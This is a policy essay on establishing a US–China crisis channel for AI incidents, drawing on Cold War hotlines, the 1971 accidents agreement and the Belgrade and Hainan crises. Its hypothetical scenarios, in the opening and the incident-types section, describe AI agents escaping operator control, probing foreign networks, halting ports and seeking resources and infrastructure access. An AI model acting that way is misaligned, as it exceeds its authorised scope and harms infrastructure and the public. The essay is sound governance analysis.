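# A dedicated US–China channel for AI crises and accidents

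## What a crisis channel is and which ones the two countries already have

A crisis channel is an arrangement that two governments make in advance to reach each other quickly in an emergency. The United States and China have several, none of them built for artificial intelligence (AI). A hypothetical case shows what an AI channel would be for. A software company in Shenzhen uses an AI agent, a program that plans and carries out long tasks by itself, to probe the company's own network for weaknesses. One night the agent starts probing other people's networks too, and by morning the cranes at two American ports have stopped. Investigators in the United States can see that the intrusion came from Chinese computers, but not whether the agent escaped its owner's control, criminals hijacked it, or the Chinese military is using the company as cover. The traces in the ports' computers could look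 much the same in all three cases, but each would call for a very different American response.

In September 2026 the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, according to their statements quoted by ChinaTechNews.com in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). *Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026) describes several crises in which China left earlier lines unanswered, so it might not answer this one either.

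### Hotlines, points of contact, notifications and dialogues

People often call any crisis channel a hotline, which blurs important differences. The Arms Control Association's *Hotline Agreements* defines a hotline as a quick link between heads of state, but it also lists lines between foreign ministries, navies and air forces. All of these are dedicated text or voice links that are available at any hour.

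The line that Washington and Moscow opened in 1963 carried only text, sent by teleprinter, because a telephone call would have made the leaders depend on rapid translation, while a written message gave them time to read it carefully before replying. Text would also help in the port case, where the useful facts are things like network addresses, which are awkward to read aloud through an interpreter.

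If the two countries had only a hotline, the American president could ask the Chinese leader within minutes whether China was behind the intrusion. The Chinese leader probably would not know. Someone in Beijing would still have to find the company, and a faster connection between the two leaders would not help with that.

A point of contact is a named office or official on each side that the government has authorised to send and receive messages. An ordinary telephone is enough, provided that the person who answers is allowed to speak for the government. In the port case, an American duty officer would ring a counterpart in Beijing who knew which regulator could reach the company and who understood what an AI agent was. Koh and Elmgren of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, say in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* that the existing lines lack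 people with the expertise to describe an AI failure, judge how serious it is and avoid misreading it.

A notification mechanism is an agreed procedure by which a government tells its counterpart that a defined kind of incident has happened, so the victim doesn't have to ask first. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to create Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which exchange the notices that arms control agreements require and are separate from the leaders' hotline. Under a similar procedure, Beijing would report that an agent had escaped, describe what it was doing and explain how to block it, perhaps before the first crane stopped.

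That only works if Beijing knows about the incident. Koh and Elmgren concede that both countries' domestic systems for reporting AI incidents are underdeveloped. According to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025), only China and the European Union had adopted reporting mandates for general-purpose AI as of July 2025, and the Chinese rule required companies to report illegal content to the government. That rule alone would not make a Chinese company report that it had lost control of an AI agent.

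A notice also does not stop or repair the damage. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, distinguishes reporting from response in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), its slides for a workshop at NIST, the American standards agency. Reporting means informing an authority within a set period after the event, while response means containing the damage as it happens and recovering from it. Engineers at the ports would still have to remove the agent from their machines, but they would have a better idea of what to look for.

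The remaining arrangement is a standing dialogue, in which the two sides meet regularly on a fixed subject whether or not there is a crisis. It is no use during a crisis but helps in the months before and after one. Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* proposes one modelled partly on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese officers have met since 1998 to discuss safety at sea and in the air. It would have four functions: working out shared definitions of AI risks and incidents, exchanging information routinely, setting up notification procedures, and reviewing incidents afterwards. Officials who had attended such meetings would already have agreed whether a runaway agent warrants a call, and they would know whom to call. Governments can have all of these arrangements at once, using a dialogue to write the notification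 procedure that the points of contact then follow over a hotline.

### What counts as an AI incident

A notification procedure needs a trigger, which requires a definition of an AI incident. Koh and Elmgren define it as a discrete event in which an AI system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property and needs an urgent, large-scale response. The port case fits this definition under any of the three explanations, which is useful because nobody knows on the first morning which one is true.

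The word "discrete" excludes problems that develop slowly. Koh and Elmgren expressly rule out gradual loss of performance and model drift, in which a model becomes less reliable over time, often because conditions no longer match the data it was trained on. This makes sense for a crisis channel, since such problems need sustained repair rather than an emergency line, but the exclusion isn't based on how much harm they do. A Chinese diagnostic model that got slightly worse every month in American clinics might hurt more people than a morning-long crane outage, yet it would never trigger an alert.

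The requirement for a large-scale response excludes many more incidents. Wei and Heim list harms to which general-purpose AI has already contributed, including a $25.6 million financial scam and the accidental deletion of all of a company's code. These were serious for the people involved but hardly warrant a call between governments. Election disinformation, also on their list, is excluded instead because it need not endanger life or property.

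Wei and Heim themselves use a looser definition, which includes near misses (events that could have caused harm but didn't) and violations of people's rights. However, they exclude security incidents, in which outsiders compromise an AI system, while Koh and Elmgren include them. They also noted that no consensus definition existed as of July 2025. For an emergency line, Koh and Elmgren's stricter test seems right to start with, because staff would soon learn to ignore a channel that carried every near miss. But "large-scale" has no number attached, so two governments could disagree in good faith about whether two idle ports are enough.

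Within the definition there are four kinds of incident, and they differ in who is likely to find out first.

An AI system can malfunction or slip out of its operators' control, which is the innocent explanation for the port case. *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl, 2024) describes a more alarming hypothetical in which an advanced model at a civilian laboratory in a third country begins accumulating resources on the world's stock markets and trying to break into systems linked to critical infrastructure. Washington and Beijing might then have only minutes to act together. The developer is most likely to notice first, but it is a company and might delay reporting the problem because of legal risk or concern for its share price.

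Another kind of incident is misuse by non-state actors, such as a criminal using an AI system that works as its makers intended. The government on whose territory the attack began may know no more than the victim does, and it may also be a victim itself. One of Koh and Elmgren's examples is a compromised AI system that attacks critical infrastructure in several countries. This should make such incidents the easiest kind for the two governments to discuss.

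Theft of model weights is a more unusual case because it may not have caused any damage yet. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model outside its developer's control. An alert about a theft would therefore be a warning of damage still to come. Sending one would be hard for a government, because it would have to tell its chief rival that one of its own most capable models had been stolen.

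Finally, a military system can fail. Ruhl imagines an American autonomous craft in the South China Sea that malfunctions or loses contact with the rest of its swarm. The American military would want the People's Liberation Army (PLA) to know that nobody ordered the craft's actions. In this case the armed forces have the facts, and they already have a line to each other.

Koh and Elmgren would use other mechanisms for incidents that are clearly adversarial and the work of a state. But as the case of the ports shows, it may take weeks to establish whether an incident fits that description.

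### The leaders' hotline of 1998

Ruhl names two main US–China crisis channels that are publicly known, one for the leaders and one for the militaries. (Freeman and McFarland add a hotline on cybercrime from 2016.)

The first channel was a telephone line between the two countries' leaders. Madeleine Albright, the American secretary of state, and Tang Jiaxuan, the Chinese foreign minister, signed the agreement in April 1998. Hathaway, Bradley and Goldsmith's *Executive Agreements Database* gives the place and date as Beijing, 29 April, and the subject as a "direct secure telephone link". The Arms Control Association dates the line's opening to June, during President Clinton's visit to China, but the White House's *Achievements of U.S.-China Summit* (1998) dates it to May. May is almost certainly right, because The Christian Science Monitor's *Clinton to China* reports that the first call took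 place on 25 May, Memorial Day. Clinton rang Jiang Zemin at 9:51 in the morning, and they talked for 40 minutes about South Asia, where India had just tested nuclear weapons.

The line carries voice calls between the American president and the Chinese leader. In its fact sheet, the White House listed the subjects as global, regional and bilateral issues, whether political, economic or security-related, so an AI incident would fit without a new agreement. The fact sheet does not explain how staff on the two sides arrange a call. Each call requires both leaders, which limits the line to incidents grave enough for a president to take up personally.

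### The Defense Telephone Link of 2008

The Defense Telephone Link (DTL) connects the two militaries. The United States first suggested it in 2003, according to AFP's *China And US Nuclear Talks Lead To New Military Hotline* (2008). The two sides signed the agreement in Shanghai on 29 February 2008, and it entered into force the same day, according to the U.S. Department of State's treaty list.

Pacific Forum, a research institute in Honolulu, describes the DTL as a link at the level of the secretary of defense. Robert Gates, then secretary, made the first call in April 2008, a short test with the Chinese defence minister, Liang Guanglie (Baker 2008, *Gates Tests Phone Connection with China*). Other officials can also use it. The following month Admiral Timothy Keating, the head of US Pacific Command, used it to offer Chinese counterparts help after the Sichuan earthquake (Garamone 2008,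 *Mullen Cites Value of Hotline, Military Contacts With China*).

Accounts differ on how long a DTL call takes to set up. Koh and Elmgren write that the DTL requires 48 hours' advance notice, which they count against it as a tool for AI incidents. Fortune's *U.S. military called China on a crisis hotline* (2023) reports that one capital relays a request to the other for a call or videoconference on encrypted lines, and the other has 48 hours or more to respond, but nothing in the agreement stops top officials from talking immediately.

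The two militaries later added rules for calls in a crisis. The side proposing an ordinary call should give 48 hours' notice, but in a crisis it may request one with no notice. It makes the request in writing, giving the names of the caller and the person requested, the reason, a preferred time and a fallback. The other side should accept or decline in writing within 24 hours, and either side may propose a different officer if the one requested is unavailable. The call should preferably take place within 48 hours of the request. The whole procedure is voluntary.

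The unqualified claim about 48 hours is therefore wrong for crises, where it would matter most. But the complaint behind it is still valid, because even a crisis request starts an exchange of paperwork that can take a day under the rules, and an AI agent can compromise many computers in that time.

The DTL also lacks a proper point of contact. The equipment works, but the person who answers on the Chinese side has no authority to use it for anything important. David Sedney, who negotiated the link for the Pentagon, told Fortune that Chinese staff picked up for test calls and holiday greetings. When the subject was more sensitive, they would promise to check with their leadership and call back, but then did not. Pacific Forum explains that senior PLA officers may not speak to foreign militaries in a crisis until civilian party leaders have approved what they will say.

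Sedney said in 2008 that the DTL was for emergencies, crises and important issues that need immediate communication, but that the two sides had yet to work out which issues those were, AFP reported. In 2015 the two countries added video and made the link a way to pass on notices under a 2014 understanding about major military activities, according to Freeman and McFarland. These uses cover a stray American drone in the South China Sea but not the stopped cranes, where an American defense secretary would be asking a Chinese defense minister about a private company's software. Using a military line might also suggest to Beijing that Washington had already decided the intrusion was an attack.

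## The 2024 proposal for an AI hotline and its Cold War models

Neither of the two main lines between Washington and Beijing would suit the stopped cranes, because one needs the president and the other connects the two militaries. In June 2024 Christian Ruhl, who manages a fund for reducing catastrophic risks at the philanthropic organisation Founders Pledge, proposed filling this gap by copying Cold War arrangements. American and Chinese officials had held their first talks on AI in Geneva the month before, and Ruhl thought they would have to agree on practical measures quickly for the talks to achieve anything.

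### Ruhl's proposal

Ruhl wants a line that covers both civilian and military AI. The two governments could set up a new line or agree to use their existing ones for AI incidents. Using existing lines would cost little, and the agreement would settle in advance whether an American defense secretary may call about a private company's software. But the same people would answer the calls, with no more authority than they have now.

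Alongside the hotline, Ruhl proposes an "AI Incidents Measures Agreement", in which the two governments would promise to tell each other about certain events. The agreement could also require notice of major training runs (the long computations that produce new models) and of new military systems that use AI. Ruhl's precedent for reporting training runs was a 2023 executive order that required American companies to report them to their own government. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

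In Ruhl's two scenarios, the American military calls to explain its stray craft in the South China Sea, and China calls Washington for help with the third country's runaway model. Neither government has to admit that one of its companies has lost control of a system. Beijing would have to admit this in the port case, which is at least as likely as the other two because private companies build many of the most capable systems in both countries.

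### How a message travelled on the 1963 hotline

Ruhl models the line on the Soviet–American hotline. In the *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Establishment of a Direct Communications Link* (1963), which the Federation of American Scientists reproduces, each government agreed to keep its end running continuously and to deliver any message promptly to its head of government. The cable ran through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, according to Atomic Archive's *Hot Line Agreement* (1963), with a radio circuit as a backup. A Finnish farmer ploughed through the cable in 1965, according to *Call me maybe*, Ruhl's earlier report on hotlines for Founders Pledge.

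The United States and the Soviet Union each wrote messages in their own language, and the recipient translated them. The Soviet Union therefore gave the Americans four sets of Russian-language teleprinters and received four English-language sets in return. Each country's embassy also handed over the tapes the other country needed to decode its messages.

For almost four years the operators sent nothing of substance. The *Hot Line* page of The Liberty Incident, a private research site, lists only yearly New Year greetings. On the morning of 5 June 1967, war broke out between Israel and its Arab neighbours, and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, sent the first real message. Kosygin and President Lyndon Johnson exchanged 20 messages in six days, according to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note*. Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, discovered that the American terminal was in the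 Pentagon and had to order an extension to the White House.

The best-documented exchange concerns the USS Liberty, an American naval ship that Israeli forces attacked on 8 June in what Israel said was an error. American carriers sent aircraft towards the ship, and Washington did not want Moscow to think the aircraft were joining the war. The documents the State Department published with Martin's *Telegram From the Commander of the Sixth Fleet* (1967) give the time of almost every step.

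| Washington time | Step |
|---|---|
| 8:52 | The Liberty reports that it is under attack |
| 9:39 | The fleet commander authorises pilots to use force to protect it |
| 10:15 | A State Department official telephones the Soviet embassy |
| 10:40 | The fleet commander recalls the aircraft |
| 11:00 | Johnson approves a message to Kosygin |
| 11:17 | American operators transmit it |
| 11:24 | Soviet operators receive it |
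| 12:20 | Soviet operators transmit Kosygin's reply |
| 12:23 | American operators receive it |
| 12:25 | A translator finishes a first version at sight |
| 12:30 | Johnson has the reply |
| 1:15 | Translators finish the official version |

Johnson got an answer 90 minutes after approving his message. Transmission took about ten of those minutes, and most of the rest went to translating the message in Moscow and deciding what to do about it. The ordinary telephone call to the embassy also arrived more than an hour before the hotline message. But the hotline reached Kosygin himself, who at once passed the news to President Nasser of Egypt, off whose coast the ship lay. Ambassador Llewellyn Thompson, who helped draft the American messages, thought this was the right way to use the line because it removed a danger of war through misunderstanding, according to the State Department's *Memorandum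 of Conversation*.

Johnson wrote that the planes' only purpose was to investigate, but the pilots had permission to destroy attackers if necessary. His message was also out of date by the time Moscow read it, because the commander had already recalled the planes. An account of what a runaway AI agent is doing could go out of date even faster.

Two days earlier, the delay had occurred within the Soviet government. Johnson had proposed that both countries support a cease-fire with an Israeli withdrawal. His message reached Moscow 22 minutes after the operators began sending it, but Kosygin took most of the day to answer. By then the Soviet delegate at the United Nations had accepted a cease-fire without a withdrawal, which Kosygin regretted. Thompson believed that Washington would probably have agreed to a cease-fire with a withdrawal. A Chinese official who had to wait for party leaders to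 approve a reply could lose an opportunity in the same way.

The operators had not even settled how to address the two leaders. Thompson remembered that Johnson's first message opened with "Comrade Kosygin", because the Americans had asked their Soviet counterparts for the proper form, and that Moscow wondered whether the president was joking. (The surviving copies of the *Message From President Johnson to Premier Kosygin* (1967) have "Chairman", so either the operators added the greeting or Thompson misremembered.)

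On 10 June Kosygin also used the line to threaten that the Soviet Union would act, if necessary by military means, unless Israel stopped its advance in Syria within hours. Because Moscow wrote in Russian, Thompson was able to check the original to make sure that it included the word "military". Johnson answered calmly but ordered the Sixth Fleet eastward. According to Saunders's *Memorandum for the Record*, CIA director Richard Helms expected Soviet submarines to report the turn at once. The two leaders exchanged six messages in just over three hours, according to the times in the U.S. State Department's *Six Days of War, June 5–10, 1967*, and the fighting died down that morning. The messages and the fleet's movement may both have helped, but Israel also had its own reasons to stop.

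In *Call me maybe*, Ruhl classified about 86 per cent of the leaders' messages from that week as crisis management and about 5 per cent as threats. Ruhl does not treat these figures as proof that the line prevented anything.

Much less is public about later uses. In October 1973, during another Arab–Israeli war, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev used the hotline to protest Israeli violations of a cease-fire, according to the National Security Archive. President Nixon replied 34 minutes after the first copy reached Washington, according to the notes to the *Letter From Soviet General Secretary Brezhnev to President Nixon* (1973). The following evening Brezhnev sent a far more alarming message, which Henry Kissinger later ranked among the most serious Soviet challenges to any president. The archived *Message From Soviet General Secretary Brezhnev to President Nixon* (1973) is filed with Kissinger's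 exchanges with the Soviet ambassador and has no hotline marking, so Brezhnev apparently did not reserve the hotline for the gravest moments.

In December 1979 President Carter used the hotline to demand that Soviet troops leave Afghanistan. UPI (1979) reported that the reply arrived early the next day. The Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, had approved the text, which survives with its minutes as *Reply to an appeal of President Carter about the issue of Afghanistan* (1979). Brezhnev rejected Carter's assessment, and the troops stayed. A collective party leadership can therefore approve a hotline reply within about a day, at least when it is rejecting a demand. This counts against the idea that Beijing's need for party approval makes a timely reply impossible.

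### The accidents agreement of 1971

The 1963 memorandum did not require either leader to send a message. The *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* (1971) introduced that requirement, and Ruhl models the AI incidents agreement on the 1971 agreement.

Under Article 2, each government must immediately notify the other of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and could create a risk of nuclear war. The owner of the weapon must also do everything possible to make it harmless or destroy it. Article 3 requires each government to notify the other if its missile warning systems detect unidentified objects, or if it finds signs of interference with those systems, where war could result. Article 4 requires advance notice of missile launches that will cross the launching country's borders in the other's direction.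 Article 5 covers other unexplained nuclear incidents, in which each government must try to prevent its own actions from being misread and may ask the other for information. Urgent messages under these articles go mainly over the hotline.

In the ports scenario, a version of Article 2 would require Beijing to report the escaped agent and try to stop it. A version of Article 3 would be easier to follow on the first morning, because Washington would have to report the intrusion once it had detected it, even before it knew who was responsible. A required report is less likely to sound like an accusation, and it gives the Chinese official something specific to investigate.

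Ruhl's notices of training runs correspond to the notices of missile launches in Article 4, but they are a much weaker measure. The other side would see a missile launch on its radar anyway, so advance notice explains an event that might otherwise cause alarm, and the recipient can check that the notice was true. A training run takes place inside a data centre, so a competitor would have little means of checking a notice of one. The competitor would also learn from it, perhaps for the first time, when to expect a new model. The two governments could leave this clause out without losing anything the port case needs.

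### The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers of 1987

The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, whose staffing later AI proposals borrow, were first conceived with a broader role. In 1983 a working group under Senators Sam Nunn and John Warner recommended offices that would watch for dangerous events around the clock and help manage crises. According to Gottemoeller and Zhukov's *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (2023), the Soviet delegation insisted on a purely nuclear role during the negotiations. The official commentary on the *Agreement on the Establishment of Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (1987), which the Federation of American Scientists reproduces, expressly rules out any role for the centers in managing crises.

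The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers opened on 1 April 1988, one in the State Department and the other in the Soviet defence ministry. Under *Protocol I to the Agreement* (1987), they exchange notices of missile launches on agreed forms, and either side may add other messages as a gesture of goodwill. Everything they exchange is confidential unless both sides agree otherwise. The American staff translate incoming messages immediately and pass them to the agencies concerned. Operators in the two capitals test the line every two hours, and representatives meet at least once a year to discuss how the system is working.

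Nobody needs a leader's permission to send a routine notice, because the governments approved the form of the notices and the occasions for sending them when they made the agreement. The same procedure would be useful for an AI channel because it would avoid the wait for party approval that delays Chinese officers on the DTL, provided that Beijing was willing to approve a class of messages in advance.

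Gottemoeller and Zhukov give two cases to show why the Centers are useful. On 11 September 2001, the United States raised its military alert while the Pentagon's link to the Russian military was down, so the deputy secretary of state used the Center to tell Moscow that the alert was not directed at Russia. In 1995, Norway notified the Russian foreign ministry that it was about to launch a research rocket, but the notice never reached the crews who ran Russia's warning system. President Yeltsin and his commanders spent several minutes considering whether to activate their nuclear briefcases. Gottemoeller and Zhukov think the Russian Center would have delivered the warning to the right people. That is plausible, since the Center is in the defence ministry, but nobody can test it. They also acknowledge that there is little public evidence that the Centers prevented an escalation.

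Their figures on everyday use are more informative. In 2022, the year Russia invaded Ukraine, Washington sent 1,182 notices under the New START arms treaty and received 891, much as in previous years. After Russia suspended the treaty in February 2023, the link stayed open for test messages and launch notices, but Russia stopped sending the treaty's other notices. Routine traffic therefore continued through a year of extreme hostility, but much of it then ended because of a political decision.

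The Centers have also handled notices about cyber incidents since 2013, and these are closer to the case of the stopped cranes. In 2020, Washington used the arrangement with European partners to report on the SolarWinds attack, in which hackers compromised a software company's product. But the American Center's records for 2017 to 2022 contain only 26 cyber notices, compared with more than 2,000 New START notices in 2022 alone. Officials regularly have something to report under a missile treaty but not under a promise to report unusual incidents, so an AI channel built on such a promise could be used nearly as rarely as the hotline was before 1967.

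### An agreement on incidents between autonomous weapons

Another Cold War model, for military AI alone, is the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, which required American and Soviet ships and aircraft to keep a safe distance and avoid simulating attacks on each other. According to Ruhl, the US National Security Commission on AI, an official advisory body, suggested an International Autonomous Incidents Agreement modeled on it, and a study by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, worked out the idea in more detail. Ruhl's fund paid for the study. Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in the PLA, has also pointed to the 1972 agreement as a way to manage US–China rivalry.

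Rules of this kind apply before anything has gone wrong, so they could make some hotline calls unnecessary. They would be harder to apply to machines. In 1972 a captain could read the rules and follow them, but with an autonomous craft, engineers have to write the rules into the software, and the other navy has to trust that they did it properly.

The United States and China have little trust to build on. Retired Chinese officers regard the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI as a bad-faith attempt to avoid negotiations on autonomous weapons, according to CNAS's *The U.S. and China Need Ground Rules for AI Dangers* (2022). American observers doubt that China is serious about those negotiations, because China would ban only weapons that kill indiscriminately and cannot be recalled. The commentary also notes that some shipboard defence systems, unlike nuclear command systems, can act without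 a human decision. A narrow rule about how close uncrewed craft may come to such ships might be possible even between governments that disagree about the principles, though it would not help the ports.

### How far the comparison holds

Nuclear weapons belonged to the governments that signed these agreements. If one malfunctioned, the government could question the crew through its chain of command. An AI incident may start in a company whose managers have reasons to keep quiet, and the government may hear of it from the victim. A duty to notify "immediately", as in the 1971 agreement, would then begin only when officials found out. Rules requiring companies to report incidents to their own government would speed up the first message more than any feature of the hotline.

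Nuclear incidents could also be ambiguous. The negotiators of 1971 wrote "unexplained incident" into their text, and Articles 3 and 5 cover cases in which neither side may know what has happened. But there was usually no doubt that the event was nuclear, whereas the stopped cranes could pass for an ordinary software fault or a ransom attack for days. An AI agreement would work better if the duty to call depended on the damage and how fast it was spreading, since both can be seen before the cause is known.

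Nuclear accidents were also rare enough that each deserved a message. Ruhl points to the thousands of entries in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, as a sign that a serious incident may be only a matter of time. Because AI incidents are so common, the threshold for sending a message would have to be high.

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the Soviet embassy in Washington gave its telegrams to a Western Union messenger, and Nikita Khrushchev once answered President Kennedy over Radio Moscow because diplomatic channels were too slow. The hotline solved this problem, but modern leaders already have telephones. In *Call me maybe*, Ruhl judged that new hotlines would probably add little because the most dangerous pairs of rivals already had them, and recommended first finding out why China does not answer. The AI proposal is compatible with this if the governments use their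 existing lines, but then most of its value has to come from the incidents agreement and the people who answer the calls.

The two governments' desire for a hotline is the hardest part of the Cold War models to copy. Thomas Schelling, an American strategist, suggested a hotline in 1958, and an attempt to set one up in early 1962 failed. Washington and Moscow signed an agreement eight months after the missile crisis, which had shown both how badly they needed one. The nuclear scares of 1983 also built support for the Centers. Washington and Beijing have had no comparable scare over AI. Ruhl argues that they should not wait for one, which is sound advice, but the Chinese leadership still lacks the motive that Khrushchev had.

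### Whether practice would make China answer

Ruhl acknowledges that China has ignored crisis channels when they mattered, including during the 2023 balloon incident, but suggests this may be an even stronger reason to work on them. In this view, Washington and Beijing have to deliberately build the shared culture of crisis communication that Washington and Moscow gained from the Cuban missile crisis.

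The events of 1967 give this only limited support. Kosygin and Johnson used the hotline heavily after nearly four years of New Year greetings, so they evidently did not need practice. The Chinese staff on the DTL had practiced with test calls and holiday greetings and still did not call back on sensitive subjects, so pleasantries do not seem to make leaders more willing to talk.

Notices with some content might work better, because junior officials could send them without new approval from senior leaders. Gottemoeller and Zhukov describe the Chinese government as unaccustomed to routine communication without constant supervision from above, though they note that it already exchanges missile-launch notices with Russia. In an August 2023 paper on nuclear risks, Beijing put preventing crises ahead of controlling them, which supports routine notices more than a hotline.

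Practice would not help if a government is deliberately not answering. A reader's comment beneath *Call me maybe* argues that answering the hotline would undermine a government's public refusal to talk. The reader would prefer to have many officials who know their counterparts, because they can keep explaining things while their leaders are not talking. That would favour an AI channel run by specialists well below the leadership, unless Beijing ordered them to stop as well.

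Ruhl's view would gain support if, after a year or two of routine AI notices, Beijing answered an urgent question about a Chinese company's agent during a week when it was refusing other contact with Washington. It would gain more if Beijing sent the first message, about a failure that Washington had not yet traced to China. If the notices stopped at the next dispute, or if China answered only when it was also a victim, the routine exchanges would have changed little. Cooperation during quiet months or after a general improvement in relations would not test Ruhl's view, because the two governments would probably be answering each other's calls anyway.

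## The unanswered calls of 1999 and 2001

Much of the doubt about whether Beijing would answer an AI channel comes from two crises in the first three years of the leaders' hotline. Koh and Elmgren write that calls on that line went unanswered after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and again after an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter near Hainan in 2001. Chinese leaders did avoid talking to Washington in both crises. But the officials involved describe messages sent through embassies and ministries, which makes it doubtful that anyone tried the hotline.

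### Belgrade, May 1999

In the spring of 1999, NATO was bombing Yugoslavia over its conduct in Kosovo, and China opposed the war. American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade just before midnight on 7 May (early on 8 May in Beijing). They killed three people and injured 20, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NATO Rejects Milosevic Claims, Doubles Air Attacks*.

The public record of the next week gives the dates of events but not the hours. President Clinton called the bombing a tragic mistake on 8 May, and sent Jiang Zemin a letter of regret and condolence on 9 May, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. By then, crowds were besieging American missions in China. On 10 May, Beijing suspended high-level military exchanges and its human rights dialogue with Washington.

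At a White House briefing that day, a reporter asked whether Clinton felt snubbed because Jiang would not take his calls. Joe Lockhart, the press secretary, replied that Clinton had sent a diplomatic message offering to talk by telephone when Jiang was ready, and that it was now up to Jiang to respond. Lockhart also said that officials in Beijing and in local governments had promised to protect American diplomats, and that the diplomats could now move in and out of their embassy. So the two governments were already settling practical matters while their leaders were not speaking.

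On 13 May Jiang gave a speech at a rally for the returning embassy staff. The same day the Chinese ambassador, Li Zhaoxing, went to the White House and said Jiang was ready to talk, according to *Clinton Calls Kosovo Crisis ‘Crucial Test’* in the Los Angeles Times. The two leaders spoke on the night of 14 May, more than six days after the bombing. Clinton again expressed regret and promised an investigation, according to *Chinese and U.S. Presidents Held Phone Conference* (2000) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

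Michael Swaine, an American scholar who spent years running unofficial crisis talks with Chinese counterparts, thinks Washington may have missed an early chance to calm the crisis by expressing "regret" instead of apologising. According to *Avoiding the Abyss* (Swaine 2024), the crisis began to ease only after Clinton apologised on 10 and 13 May and ordered American missions in China to lower their flags. Many Chinese still believe the United States bombed the embassy on purpose.

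### Hainan, April 2001

The second crisis began on a Sunday morning, when a Chinese fighter collided with the plane it was shadowing, a US Navy EP-3 that was listening to military communications off the coast. The fighter crashed and its pilot, Wang Wei, died. The EP-3's crew of 24 landed their damaged plane at a military airfield on Hainan, where the Chinese detained them.

Two officials left detailed accounts. Tang Jiaxuan, the foreign minister who had signed the hotline agreement in 1998, told the Chinese side in a memoir, *Remembering the 2001 Airplane Incident Between China and the United States* (2009). Darryl Johnson, who coordinated the response at the State Department, gave his account in an interview published in ADST's *A U.S.-Chinese Mid-Air Collision and the Letter of Two Sorries* (2016). The following sequence is based on both.

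| Beijing time | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 April, 9:07 | The aircraft collide |
| Within an hour | Chinese forces on Hainan start searching for the pilot |
| 15:00 | US Pacific Command announces the collision on its website |
| 18:00 or later | Tang, in transit at Nice airport, hears the news |
| 19:00 | Zhou Wenzhong of the foreign ministry receives the American ambassador, Joseph Prueher |
| 2 April, evening | Zhou and Prueher meet again |
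| 3 April, late evening | American officials see the crew for the first time |
| 4 April | Jiang leaves for Latin America and puts Hu Jintao in charge; Tang meets Prueher |
| 5–8 April | The embassy submits six drafts of a letter |
| 11 April, 17:30 | Prueher delivers the final letter |
| 12 April | The crew flies home |

Prueher had been asking for a meeting since he learned of the collision. Darryl Johnson recalled that nobody was at the foreign ministry, which apparently had no equivalent of the State Department's 24-hour operations centre. He said Americans later heard that most senior leaders had been out of town planting trees. Johnson put the wait at almost 12 hours, but counting from the collision at 9:07, it was slightly under ten.

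Jim Moriarty, the embassy's political counsellor, remembered a much longer silence. He says in *Eleven Days Part II*, The Wire China's oral history of the crisis, that the Chinese took three days to respond. He may have meant a useful response, because at the first meeting Zhou only protested and blamed the American pilot. The ministry then promised American officials access to the crew on the second day, but the officers on Hainan kept them waiting until late on the third. The Americans concluded that the foreign ministry's commitments did not necessarily bind the military.

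Attempts to reach more senior people also failed. Colin Powell, the secretary of state, tried to telephone Qian Qichen, a vice premier, and was told that Qian was "not available". Dennis Wilder, then head of the CIA's China analysts, told The Wire China that Jiang, the foreign minister and the defence minister would not come to the phone either. But when Powell sent Qian a letter on 4 April, Qian replied, according to Tang.

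Zhou and Prueher did most of the bargaining, meeting eleven times between 5 and 10 April. The first American draft expressed only concern about the pilot. The fifth, on the evening of 8 April, used the words "very sorry", acknowledged that the plane had entered Chinese territory without permission, and dropped a demand that China return the plane by 7 May. Tang writes that this draft basically met China's demands. Beijing presented the final letter to its public as an apology, but Washington insisted that it was not one.

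Darryl Johnson was probably wrong to believe that the talks almost stopped when Jiang left and resumed when Jiang came back on about 9 April. Jiang had set off on a tour of six countries only five days before that, and in Tang's account the drafts moved fastest while Jiang was away. Jiang had delegated the matter to Hu, so his absence did not necessarily prevent a decision.

### Whether anyone used the hotline

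In 1999 Clinton sent Beijing a diplomatic message offering to talk, and Jiang accepted through the Chinese ambassador. The hotline may have carried their call on 14 May, but Jiang had already agreed to it.

In 2001 the embassy approached the foreign ministry, and ministers wrote letters. Wilder's remark that Jiang would not get on the phone suggests that the White House at least asked about a call. But *China* (Cole, 2001), a brief item on the military news site StrategyPage, reported that President Bush thought the crew had come home because he had decided not to telephone Jiang. A call would have made Jiang look as if he was giving in to American pressure. Cole names no source, and if the White House had failed to get Jiang on the phone, it would have had reason to describe the lack of a call as its own decision. Both accounts can be true if officials asked whether Jiang would talk and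 Bush then let the matter drop.

Koh and Elmgren's statement is more specific than the public evidence supports. Jiang put off talking to Clinton for six days and apparently did not talk to Bush at all during the 2001 crisis, but there is no good evidence that an American president used the hotline and got no answer. Archives that are still closed may contain a record of a hotline call from either crisis.

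The difference matters because staff have to arrange a call between leaders, and a leader who doesn't want to talk can refuse at that stage. According to Ni (2009), in *江泽民与中美关系* (*Jiang Zemin and Sino-US Relations*), the Chinese premier, Zhu Rongji, assured journalists on 15 March 2001, two weeks before the collision, that the channel between Jiang and Bush was open. The equipment may well have been working, but either leader could still refuse a call.

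### Who could speak, and what they knew

The usual explanation for the silence is that Chinese diplomats, like the PLA officers on the DTL, could not say anything until the top leadership had settled on a position. Moriarty thought the Chinese handled both crises the same way, by waiting for their leaders to decide. Wilder says Chinese contacts still give this explanation: "Our system does not allow for that kind of free play."

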